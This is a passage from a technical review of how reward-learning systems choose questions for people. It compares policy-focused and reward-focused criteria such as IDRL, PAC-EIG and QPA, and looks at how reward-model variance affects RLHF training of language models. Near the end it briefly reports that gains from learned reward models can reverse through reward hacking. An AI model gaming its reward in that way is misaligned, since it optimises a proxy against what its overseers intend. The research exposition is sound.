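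score(s₀) = I(demonstration from s₀; all labels)

The system estimates this score by drawing many possible sets of Q* values from its belief, working out the labels for each, and simulating the demonstrations that would follow. Draws with the same labels count as one possibility, so telling apart two reward functions that imply the same labels does not raise the score. In the tests by Bajgar and colleagues, updating the belief took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes per question, and scoring the starting states added almost no time.

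The middle label leaves a gap between "correct" and "not correct". With only two labels, for acceptable and unacceptable regret, actions just above and just below the threshold would lead to almost identical demonstrations, so a demonstration might provide very little information about the label. If the policy's action is correct, the person chooses it at least as often as any alternative. If an alternative is better by at least (1 − γ)ε, the person chooses that alternative at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often as the policy's action, where β measures the person's reliability.

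While choosing questions, the system uses the policy that picks the action most likely to be the best in each state. In the example with returns of 0, +50 and −100, this is one of the risky actions, because the safe action is never the best. The system doesn't have to act on this choice, since the person provides the demonstrations. With |A| actions, the chosen action has at least a 1/|A| probability of being the best, so the system always has two realistic possibilities to distinguish until it reaches the PAC standard.

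### Weighting mistakes by how often they occur

PAC-EIG treats a mistake in a rarely visited state as seriously as one in a common state. This is useful if the robot might start anywhere. For a fixed starting point, Bajgar and colleagues offer a weighted version based on the identity

regret = Σₛ f(s) · (immediate regret in s)

where f(s) is the current policy's visitation frequency and the immediate regret in s is relative to the best action there. The weighted version multiplies each immediate regret by f(s) before assigning a label.

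Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, so the threshold is 0.1. A mistake with an immediate regret of 2 normally gets the label "not correct". If the visitation frequency is 0.01, the weighted regret is 0.02 and the label changes to "approximately correct". If the frequency is 0.5, the weighted regret is 1 and the label stays the same.

The weighted version keeps the same threshold, but its labels no longer guarantee that the total regret is below ε. In a grid with 100 states, each weighted regret could be just under 0.1, for a total of almost 10. A similar guarantee would require a lower threshold or a separate check of the total regret.

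### What determines the number of demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues prove a limit for the unweighted version in three steps. If no policy meets the PAC standard, there must be a state where the current policy's action has a probability of at least δ/|S| of being "not correct", where |S| is the number of states. The same action also has a reasonable chance of being the best. Since these two possibilities lead to different demonstrations, a demonstration there provides at least

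δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4 · |A|² · (|A| − 1)³ · |S|)

nats of information about the labels.

The labels have a finite entropy at the outset, at most ln 3 · |S| · |A| · (|A| − 1) across all the policies the system might use. Dividing this by the minimum information per demonstration gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations:

4 · ln 3 · |A|³ · (|A| − 1)⁴ · |S|² / (δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

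For a grid with 100 states and five actions, with γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 9 trillion demonstrations. In Bajgar and colleagues' tests on such a grid, the weighted version met the PAC standard within 50 demonstrations. They do not claim that the limit is tight. In practice, it means the system can't get stuck asking useless questions before it has a good enough policy.

The formula does show what makes the guarantee expensive. Each row below changes one number in the grid example.

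| Change | Increase in the limit |
|---|---|
| Halve the permitted failure probability δ | 2 times |
| Halve the permitted regret ε | 3.9 times |
| Double the number of states | 4 times |
| Lower the person's reliability β from 4 to 1 | 16 times |
| Raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 | 96 times |
| Double the number of actions | 205 times |

A higher γ has such a large effect because it gives a policy's mistakes more time to add up, so the system must detect smaller ones. An unreliable person makes these small mistakes harder to detect. The dependence on the number of states is partly an artefact of the proof, since Bajgar and colleagues note that states the robot can't reach within about 1/(1 − γ) steps don't need to be counted.

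Bajgar and colleagues say their result is the first of its kind for choosing demonstrations from an imperfect person. Earlier theory assumed that the person always takes the best action, so seeing one action in each state is enough to learn the best policy.

### A reward-focused twin and an older rule

Reward-EIG, their criterion for learning the reward itself, uses the same calculation but replaces the labels with the reward function r:

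score(s₀) = I(demonstration from s₀; r)

A system that uses Reward-EIG may keep asking about a state that the policy already avoids, to measure how bad that state is. PAC-EIG would give that question a score of zero once the policy's choice was certain to be correct.

In 2009, Lopes and colleagues proposed the first criterion for choosing demonstrations. They ask the person for an action in the state where the person's action probabilities are most uncertain. Bajgar and colleagues call this measure *policy entropy* and criticize it with an example that has two states, each with two actions, and a person with β = 2.

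In the first state, each action is independently worth 2 with a probability of 10% and 3 with a probability of 90%. The actions are equally good 82% of the time, and each is better than the other 9% of the time. The person's action probabilities therefore have three possible values, with an entropy of

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 2 · 0.09 log₂ 0.09 = 0.86 bits

In the second state, one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is always worth 1. The first action is better either way, but the person would choose it with a probability of 99.97% if it is worth 5 and 99.9994% if it is worth 7. The two cases are equally likely, so the policy entropy is 1 bit. The rule therefore selects a question about the second state, even though the answer can't improve the policy.

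PAC-EIG gives the second state a score of zero because it is certain which action is better. In the first state, the policy's action has a 9% chance of being worse than the alternative, and one demonstrated action provides 0.05 bits of information about whether the policy's action is worse.

Policy entropy also fails as a criterion for learning the reward. The person would almost always choose the same action in the second state, so one demonstrated action there provides only 0.00015 bits about the reward. One in the first state provides 0.09 bits, so Reward-EIG would also select the first state. Policy entropy fails because it measures how uncertain the system is about the person's action probabilities without accounting for how much a single action can reveal about them.

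A later method by Kweon and colleagues scores each state by how unpredictable the person's next action is. It fails when several actions are equally good, because the person then chooses among them at random and the state's score stays high no matter how many demonstrations the system receives.

### When mistakes count during learning

The criteria above are for a system that can ask about bad behaviour without penalty. If a system learns while it is already working, the return it loses in the meantime also matters. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, address this problem. In each episode, the system runs two policies and the person compares the resulting trajectories. The system chooses a policy to maximise

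mean return + (λ/2) · information gain about a learning target

where λ sets the importance of information. Suppose one policy has a mean return of 5 and an information gain of 0.1, while another has a mean return of 4 and an information gain of 1. With λ = 2, the totals are 5.1 and 5, so the system chooses the policy with the higher return. With λ = 3, they are 5.15 and 5.5, and it chooses the more informative policy.

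Qi and colleagues bound the total regret over all episodes, averaged over the system's initial belief. For a finite environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the total after T episodes grows no faster than H²√(SAT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the average regret per episode therefore halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

This objective does not minimise the number of answers, because the person has to compare two trajectories in every episode. Its information term normally measures what the system would learn about the whole environment, including how the environment responds to actions, rather than about the policy specifically. When there are many states, Qi and colleagues replace this learning target with a simplified version of the environment. The term also includes information from individual rewards, which the system never sees,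 so it can overstate what a comparison reveals.

### Trajectories from policies, questions from experimental design

A method can also combine the two aims. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses policies to generate trajectories and a reward-focused rule to choose which ones the person compares. The system draws reward weights from a Gaussian around its current estimate and trains a policy on them, much as in Thompson sampling. It pairs a trajectory from this policy with one from the policy trained on the current estimate, and repeats this without asking the person anything until it has a large enough batch.

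The system then selects comparisons by D-optimal design, which aims to shrink the confidence region for the reward weights as much as possible. It may repeat a comparison, and it stops when it has gained as much information, by this measure, as it would from asking every comparison in the batch once. People can answer the questions in a batch in parallel, and the number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of trajectory pairs.

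Generating the trajectories in this way avoids some of the waste of a reward-focused rule, because anything the plausible policies share, such as the cherry, cancels out of the comparisons. But D-optimal design doesn't weight the remaining differences by how much they matter. If some pairs differ in the room where the robot serves coffee and others in the colour of the mug, it can divide the questions equally between the two.

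Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also analyse a simpler algorithm, which has a version for pure exploration. This version draws reward weights around zero instead of around the current estimate, so it trains policies to produce poorly understood features even if those features are bad according to the estimate. Regret during learning can be high, but the final policy's regret falls in proportion to 1/√T.

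In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, with synthetic preferences and 10 runs per algorithm, the method for limiting total regret performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needed significantly fewer comparisons than versions that asked about every pair. The experiment supports selecting which trajectories to compare, but it didn't include a policy-focused rule for selecting them.

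### Choosing a treatment

Giordani, Even and colleagues (October 2026) compare the two aims more directly in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*. They consider two treatments for Parkinson's disease that affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and cognition. A clinician compares pairs of outcome profiles, and the system learns how to weigh the outcomes against each other. For each type of patient, the best treatment depends only on Ψ, the probability that the clinician would prefer the outcome of the first treatment to that of the second. If Ψ is above 0.5, the system recommends the first treatment.

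Their criterion chooses the comparison with the highest information gain about Ψ, averaged over the patients. They compared it with random selection, information gain about the clinician's whole utility function, and information gain about the answers to individual comparisons between the treatments' outcomes. The patient data were partly synthetic, and a known utility function stood in for the clinician.

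When the treatments had moderately different effects, the new criterion led to a regret of 0.012 after 80 comparisons. This was about a quarter of the regret from learning the whole utility function and a third of the regret from learning the individual answers. When the differences were twice as large, the new criterion's mean squared error in Ψ was 14 times lower than that from learning the utility function and 5 times lower than that from learning the answers. When the treatments had almost the same effects, the three criteria were equally accurate and all beat random selection.

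The criterion still gives information about Ψ the same weight whether or not the best treatment is in doubt. A patient whose Ψ is almost certainly above 0.5 counts as much in the average as one whose Ψ could be above or below 0.5.

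## When policy-focused questions help in simulated tasks

The experiments on IDRL and PAC-EIG use simulated people to compare the two aims. The advantage of policy-focused questions ranges from very large to none, and depends mostly on how much of the reward the system can ignore without making the policy worse.

### Rewards that do not affect the choice

Lindner and colleagues built two small environments, Chain and Junction, that each isolate one reason for taking the policy into account. A third, Gridworld, is closer to the food example. They ran each environment 30 times, with a different random seed each time.

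Chain is a row of 20 states. In the first ten, both of the agent's actions move it to the right, so it has no choice there. In the last ten, it can go left or right. Questions about the first ten states are less useful for improving the policy, but they can still help because the system assumes that nearby states have similar rewards. The rewards of two neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.95, so a rating of one reveals a lot about the other. The correlation between the first and eleventh states is only 0.004, so a rating of the first reveals almost nothing about the states where the agent has a choice.

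In Junction, the agent reaches a fork and chooses one of two paths, then wanders back and forth along it at random. Every state on the lower path has a reward of 0.8. Rewards on the upper path range from 0.26 to 0.91 and average 0.62. The lower path is better, but a system that searches for the single highest reward would favor the upper one.

Gridworld has 100 squares and 20 objects of ten types. Any two neighbouring squares have a 30% chance of a wall between them, so some objects are out of reach. Rating an unreachable object is useful only if the robot can reach another of the same type.

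IDRL found better policies with fewer questions in all three environments, whether the simulated person rated single states or compared two of them. But its reward model usually had a higher squared error over the whole state space than the models from the other criteria. So the questions that best improve the policy can differ from those that make the reward model most accurate, at least in environments that Lindner and colleagues designed partly to show this.

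### When there is little to ignore

The advantage was much smaller in Driver, a simulated three-lane highway with one other car. The reward depends on the car's distance from the centre of a lane, its speed, its heading and how close it is to the other car. Lindner and colleagues drew 200 reward functions at random, found a good policy for each, and let the system ask for a comparison of any two of those policies. IDRL beat all the other criteria, but its lead over information gain about the reward was small.

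Two aspects of the design probably explain this. There were only four weights to learn, so most of them affected most driving decisions. The list of questions was also policy-focused from the start, since every trajectory on it was good under some reward function.

Bajgar and colleagues found a similar result in a grid with only three unknown rewards, for mud, water and lava. PAC-EIG and its reward-focused counterpart, Reward-EIG, both led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. The grid also contains a "jail", a square the robot can never leave and where all actions are equally good. Kweon and colleagues' rule selected the jail every time, which yielded no useful information.

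### Where the robot starts

Bajgar and colleagues also tested larger grids in which every square has its own unknown reward. In one 10 × 10 grid, the robot always starts from one of two squares. The person demonstrates a single action per question and rarely makes mistakes (β = 4). The average regret of the visitation-weighted version of PAC-EIG over 16 runs reached zero by the 50th question. Reward-EIG and the value-at-risk rule of Brown and colleagues both had higher regret.

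In an 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the advantage disappeared. PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG were about equally good at reducing regret and learning the reward, and the value-at-risk rule roughly matched them. A robot that can start from any square has to make a good choice in every square, so it can ignore much less of the reward.

The unweighted version of PAC-EIG, which treats mistakes in all squares alike, did no better than Reward-EIG in the two-start grid. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the weighted version's better performance to the weighting. A policy-focused criterion can therefore still select questions about irrelevant states.

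A reward-focused criterion with the same weighting might therefore have done nearly as well, but the main experiments don't include one. The 8 × 8 grid is also smaller than the other grid, and its simulated person is less reliable (β = 2). The contrast between the two grids fits the theory well, but because of these other differences, it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting states.

### Few answers and a long corridor

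IDRL's largest advantage is in two robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In both, a robot has to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. One task uses a swimming robot with a jointed body, and the other uses a four-legged "ant". The simulated person rates short clips of movement, giving higher scores for faster movement towards the goal. The reward model has 39 weights, three for each cell, and the system can ask only 20 questions.

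All the criteria chose from clips that the same exploration policy had produced by moving along the whole corridor. Differences in the results therefore come from how each criterion selected questions, not from which questions were available. The table gives the regret after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
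| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |

Uniform sampling picks questions at random, and expected improvement looks for clips that might score higher than any so far. Neither active baseline beat uniform sampling. Both spread their questions over the whole corridor, which left fewer than two per cell. IDRL first asked about clips near the start, because its early policies went no farther. As the policies improved and the robot began to move, IDRL asked about clips farther along the corridor.

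IDRL still beat the baselines when Lindner and colleagues trained the candidate policies only once, at the beginning. Even policies based on the initial belief helped the system find some of the useful questions. But regret was about three times as high as with 20 updates in the swimming task, and more than five times as high in the ant task. Four updates worked nearly as well as 20 in the swimming task, but not in the ant task.

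A related method, in which a learner explores an environment while inferring the reward from an expert's actions, has the same weakness. According to *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it can do as badly as random exploration if the learner updates its exploration policy too rarely.

IDRL took about 40 hours to run in the corridor tasks, compared with 2 to 3 for the baselines, or nearly two extra hours of computing per question. The extra time is reasonable if each answer requires an engineer to inspect a robot, but not if someone can rate a clip in a few seconds and is willing to rate a hundred more. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that training several policies to select questions doesn't scale to tasks where training even one policy takes a lot of computation.

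### Neural-network reward models

Lindner and colleagues tested the neural-network version of IDRL on eight standard MuJoCo tasks, including running, hopping and balancing a pole. They ran each method five times per task, and each run used 1,400 comparisons of 40-step clips. They scored policies on a scale where a policy that acts at random gets 0 and one trained on the true reward gets 100.

Averaged over the eight tasks, IDRL learned good policies significantly faster than uniform sampling or information gain about the reward. But while it was clearly better in Hopper, it was about equal in Walker2d and worse than uniform sampling in a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run. Lindner and colleagues used HalfCheetah to decide how often to update IDRL's candidates, so a poor choice of that setting is unlikely to account for the result there. With only five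 runs per task, chance could explain some of these differences.

Policy-focused questions may also help less in these tasks than in the corridor. In the walking and running tasks, most of the reward comes from moving forward, and the reward follows the same rule everywhere. An answer about any clip can therefore help the system learn what it needs for every policy.

The methods in this comparison did not choose from the same set of questions. All of them could ask about clips from the main policy, but only IDRL could also ask about clips from its candidate policies. IDRL's better average could therefore come from a better way of choosing questions or from having a more varied set to choose from.

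Lindner and colleagues checked this with an *ablation*, a version of the method with one part removed, which kept IDRL's way of choosing questions but took clips only from the main policy. It usually did worse than the full method, so the extra clips account for part of the advantage, but it did better in Swimmer. Lindner and colleagues suggest that much of the variation between tasks may come from which questions were available, and that generating questions in another way might work better than generating them from the candidates.

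The full method took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 20 for the baselines, because it trains four policies instead of one. This relative increase in computing time is much smaller than in the corridor tasks, but the benefit is less reliable.

No one appears to have independently replicated IDRL's results. Lindner and colleagues themselves got worse results from an earlier method, maximum regret, than its inventors, Wilde and colleagues, had reported, and without the original code they couldn't find out why.

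### Asking about what the policy does now

The baselines in the MuJoCo test already used *on-policy* questions, which are about the behaviour of the policy currently being trained. Many other systems choose questions from a large store of past behaviour, much of it produced by earlier versions of the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this use of old behaviour is why sophisticated selection criteria often barely beat random selection.

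In the first example, an agent has to cross an open square to reach a corner. The system can ask only eight questions, each comparing two five-step clips. Choosing clips at random and choosing those on which reward models disagreed both tended to select places the current policy no longer visited. The answers might have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the policy improve.

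Their remedy, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), keeps a short list of the most recent trajectories, usually ten, and picks clips from them at random. It uses only one reward model, needs no uncertainty estimate, and trains no candidate policies.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF, which both choose questions by disagreement among three reward models. PEBBLE, which is widely used, stores past experience and updates its reward labels whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds artificial answers to PEBBLE's training data where the reward model is already confident. The tests covered six movement tasks and three in which a robot arm opens or unlocks something. The table shows averages over five runs. Scores for the arm task are success rates in percent, and the last column is for a policy trained on the true reward.

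| Task and number of answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (100) | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running (100) | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running (1,000) | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing (10,000) | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Arm, opening a door (3,000) | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA had the highest average of the three methods in all 15 combinations of task and number of answers that Hu and colleagues report. With 60 answers it scored 672 in the walking task, more than PEBBLE scored with 150 answers. But results varied widely between runs, especially for the robot arm. In the door-unlocking task, QPA succeeded 80% of the time and PEBBLE 74%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for each, so five runs are too few to tell which is better.

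QPA differs from PEBBLE in two other ways. It draws half of the policy's training experience from recent trajectories, and it cuts each pair of clips into many shorter pairs to get more training data from each answer. The numbers in the table reflect all three changes. But when Hu and colleagues changed only the choice of questions in PEBBLE, performance still improved considerably on three movement tasks.

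Taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store of past behaviour lowered performance, which suggests that questions about old behaviour were mostly wasted. A list with too few recent trajectories can also cause problems, because their clips tend to look alike.

Hu and colleagues support their method with an upper limit on error. If the reward model is wrong by ε on average in the states that the current policy visits, the resulting error in the estimated value of that policy is at most

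ε / (1 − γ)

plus any error in the value estimate itself. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the first part is at most 1. But this limit applies only to the policy that the system already has. It doesn't establish that the reward model is accurate about a better policy that visits other states, so on-policy questions can improve a policy step by step without revealing that a very different one would be better.

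The results still show that a system can get some of the benefit of policy-focused questions with little computation, by drawing questions from the right behaviour instead of scoring each one. A test in *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents for several people with different preferences, is consistent with this. Selecting the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than necessary gave only a modest gain over random selection. How much behaviour each question showed mattered more than which clips the system picked.

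### Choosing from recorded behaviour

A system that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't produce fresh behaviour to ask about, so the scoring rule has to do more of the work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train several reward models and then a value function for each, which estimates future rewards. For two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, and two value functions Vᵢ and Vⱼ, the score is

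|(Vᵢ(τ₁) − Vⱼ(τ₁)) − (Vᵢ(τ₂) − Vⱼ(τ₂))|

Suppose one value function gives the two trajectories values of 8 and 5, and another gives them 6 and 3. The values differ by 2 for each trajectory, but under both functions the first trajectory is better by 3, so the score is 0. If the second function gave values of 6 and 7 instead, the score would be 4, and the two functions would rank the trajectories differently. The rule ignores uncertainty that affects both trajectories equally, for the same reason that IDRL ignores the cherry.

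Yang and colleagues report strong results with as few as ten comparisons in simulated robot-arm tasks. Their method also makes policy training more cautious where the value functions disagree, so its lead over earlier methods doesn't come only from better questions.

### Simulated answers and real ones

Hu and colleagues also ran a small test with human answers. Two people, who apparently both co-wrote the paper, gave 100 preferences for the running cheetah and could skip pairs they found hard to judge. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one task, and the two people may have known what the method was meant to do, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is for ordinary users.

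In the test, the simulated answers also differed from the real ones. The simulated person judged clips only by forward speed, so it preferred a cheetah sliding forward while lying down to one standing still. People would normally prefer the standing one. The agent trained on real preferences moved more naturally, while the one trained on simulated preferences sometimes rolled over.

Simulated people can also make on-policy questions look better than they are. As a policy converges, its trajectories become more alike and harder for a person to compare, but a simulated person that adds up the true rewards still answers correctly. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, therefore made their simulated person inconsistent whenever two clips had similar returns. Methods that train a single policy then performed substantially worse. Their own method, which compares clips from several deliberately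 different policies, was considerably more robust.

### When the best policy is not a candidate

If the initial belief gives the truly best policy a 10% chance of being the best, IDRL's five random draws miss it 59% of the time. If IDRL draws five new candidates after each of 20 questions, and the chance stays at 10%, every draw misses that policy in only about one in 38,000 runs. If IDRL draws candidates only once, it can't add a missed policy later, which helps explain why it did worse in the corridor with fewer updates.

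More draws don't help if training can't find the policy even under the right reward function. In the food example, if somebody opens the wall in front of the pear and the robot doesn't find the new route while choosing candidates, it will ask only about the apple and the corn. If it then finds the route in its final round of training, its expected regret is 0.24, compared with 0.09 if it had also asked about the pear. If it never finds the route, its expected regret is 0.34, and a rating of the pear would not have helped. A reward-focused criterion therefore protects against missing the route while choosing candidates, but only if the final round of training finds it.

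Driss and colleagues found that on-policy questions can also trap a system at a policy that is better than any similar policy but worse than some very different one. People compare clips of what the policy already does, so the reward model improves mainly on that behavior. Their method, PB², trains several policies. One learns from the learned reward alone, while the others also receive a bonus for visiting states that make them easy to tell apart, as long as their estimated return stays close enough to that of the first policy.

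Hu and colleagues found that more varied questions made performance worse, but their added variety came from clips of old behaviour, much of which the agent had good reason to abandon. Driss and colleagues instead added clips from new policies that do fairly well under the current reward model. Variety is therefore most likely to help when it comes from policies that could still be the best, which is also the reasoning behind IDRL.

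### When the system is too sure of itself

A policy can also disappear from the candidates because the system is *overconfident* about the reward, meaning that it assigns too little probability to reward functions that could well be true. Suppose the system estimates that the kitchen is better than the study by 1, and the correct standard deviation for this difference is also 1. The study then has a 16% chance of being better, and five draws include it at least once 58% of the time. If the system wrongly uses a standard deviation of 0.25, five draws include the study only about once in 6,300 rounds. The system will then almost never ask about the two rooms, even though its preference for the kitchen has a 16% chance of being wrong.

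Reward-focused criteria are less sensitive to one form of overconfidence. If the system underestimates every standard deviation by a factor of four and all ratings have equal noise, the Gaussian information-gain rule still selects the same next question, because every variance shrinks by the same factor. Thompson sampling can select a different one, because the spread of the belief shrinks while the means don't change. But a neural network may be overconfident only about behaviour it has rarely seen, and then both types of criterion can overlook the questions that matter most.

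Driss and colleagues found evidence of a related failure with an *ensemble*, a group of reward networks trained separately. They gave each policy its own reward network, as a simple form of Thompson sampling. In a navigation task, the networks soon became very similar, and the policies followed overlapping paths. The method behaved much like QPA, which doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward. Driss and colleagues conclude that ordinary ensembles are a poor substitute for a proper belief about the reward.

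This result doesn't apply directly to IDRL's neural-network version, which doesn't use an ensemble, but that version's own shortcuts can also make it overconfident. A designer could check for this failure by measuring how differently the candidates behave. If they all behave the same way after a few answers, the system may have found the best policy or stopped considering the alternatives too soon.

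### Which conditions favour which criterion

The first four rows of the table are based on direct comparisons between policy-focused and reward-focused criteria. The other rows also draw on tests of where the questions come from, on running times, or on the arguments above about candidates and beliefs.

| Condition | What it favours | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the reward cannot affect the choice of policy | Policy-focused questions | Chain, Junction, Gridworld and both corridor tasks |
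| The robot starts from a few known places | Policy-focused questions weighted by visitation frequency | 10 × 10 grid with two starts |
| The robot may start anywhere | Neither clearly | 8 × 8 grid |
| The reward has only a few unknown parts, and most decisions depend on them | Either, with at most a small lead for policy-focused questions | Driver and the jail grid |
| The reward model is a neural network | Policy-focused questions on average, but not in every task | Eight MuJoCo tasks |
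| The store of possible questions contains a lot of outdated behaviour | On-policy questions, even if selected at random | QPA's movement tasks |
| Good policies are hard to find, or the belief is overconfident | Reward-focused questions or deliberately varied policies | PB²'s navigation task and the calculations above |
| Answers are cheap and policy training is expensive | Random or reward-focused questions | Running times in the corridor tasks |

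## Whether training reaches the policy that the reward model ranks best

Reward-focused and policy-focused criteria both usually assume that, after the last question, training finds the policy with the highest return on the learned reward. Language-model training often stops well before reaching that policy. How far it gets depends partly on how widely the reward model spaces its scores, and neither kind of criterion accounts for this spacing.

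### The same ranking with different gaps

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties of a reward model. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs of responses that it puts in the same order as the true reward does. *Reward variance* is the variance of its scores over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt:

reward variance = Σ π(y) · (r̂(y) − r̄)²

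Here π(y) is the probability of response y, r̂(y) is its score, and r̄ is the policy's mean score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them.

Language models usually learn from a reward model by *policy gradient*, which raises the probability of responses that score above the mean and lowers the probability of those below it. In the simplest kind of policy, called tabular, each response has its own adjustable number θ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(θ(y)). The slope of the mean score with respect to θ(y) is

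π(y) · (r̂(y) − r̄)

If all the likely responses score close to the mean, every slope is close to zero and training barely changes the policy.

Suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and their true rewards are −1, 0 and 1. One reward model scores them correctly, and another scores them −0.01, 0 and 0.01. The table shows the first training step, with a step size of 1.

| | Gaps of 1 | Gaps of 0.01 |
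|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.67 | 0.000067 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.47 | 0.0047 |
| Probability of the best response after the step | 0.448 | 0.334 |
| Rise in the mean true reward | 0.22 | 0.0022 |

With the second model, the policy goes through much the same changes, but about a hundred times as slowly. The two models would be identical under distances such as STARC, which ignore positive scaling.

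With a KL penalty, the gaps between scores matter even if training never stops. The policy that maximises the mean score minus λ times the KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r̂(y)/λ). With λ = 0.05, a common setting, the first model leads to a policy that almost always gives the best response, while the second leads to one that gives it only 40% of the time.

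### What Razin and colleagues prove

Their three main theorems concern training with exact gradients and very small steps. The first applies to any language model that generates text one token at a time in the usual way. For the mean reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training must take at least a time proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. The limit holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own scores. Earlier work had established that low variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

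The constant in the limit depends on the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. That sensitivity can grow during training, which could in theory make up for low variance. Lowering the variance by a factor of 10,000, as in the example, raises the minimum time 22-fold. For a tabular policy, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger limit, proportional to one over the square root of the variance. The same reduction in variance raises this limit 100-fold, which matches the example.

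The second theorem is about tabular policies. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which it rises quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and puts nearly every other pair in the wrong order. With 100 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 2%. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the good response, provided the KL penalty is not too strong. A more general version covers almost any two levels of accuracy. Both versions show only that such reward models exist, so they don't imply that accurate ones tend to make training slow.

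The third theorem, also for tabular policies, is that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. Training with either model is fast if the starting policy already gives that model's high-scoring response fairly often, and arbitrarily slow if the policy almost never gives it. This is true even if all the starting policies have the same mean true reward.

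### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts for which the two responses came from the policy instead of the dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which doesn't change the order of the responses to any prompt.

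| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

They first rescaled every model so that its scores had the same overall spread across prompts and responses. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which can't help a policy choose between responses to a prompt. By this measure, only about a quarter of the variation in the true reward was useful for training.

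Training on the shrunken model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. The policy received almost no signal from half of its prompts, which helps explain the slow progress, but ordinary reward-model training is unlikely to produce such a pattern. The comparison with the unaltered true reward is more informative because training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more in the first couple of epochs (about one pass through the prompts) than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

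Across the six reward models, the rise in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. But six models are very few, and the shrunken one, which had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, moves both correlations in the direction the theory predicts. In four further sets of runs with a smaller policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. In all five sets, an average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise better than variance alone.

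Razin and colleagues also trained several policies on four public reward models. For each of three policies with about a billion parameters, a different reward model raised the true reward the most, though for one policy the top two were too close to separate. The reward model with the highest variance always raised its own score the most but never raised the true reward the most. But for all three policies with about 3 billion parameters, the same reward model produced the highest average true reward. That model also scored best on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy, so choosing by accuracy would have worked well there.

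### What rescaling fixes

In the three-response example, multiplying the second model's scores by 100 removes the problem, with or without the KL penalty. But in practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. Razin and colleagues point out that when reward variance is low, noise may dominate these estimates, and rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. In their preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the overall pattern. Multiplying all scores by the same factor also can't repair the shrunken model, because its scores are too small on only half of the prompts.

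GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation among the sampled responses, which would largely cancel the shrinking. If training samples just two responses per prompt, it only matters which one scored higher, not by how much. But GRPO also enlarges meaningless differences. *Smooth Operator* (2026) warns that it can add a lot of noise when all the responses to a prompt earn very low rewards.

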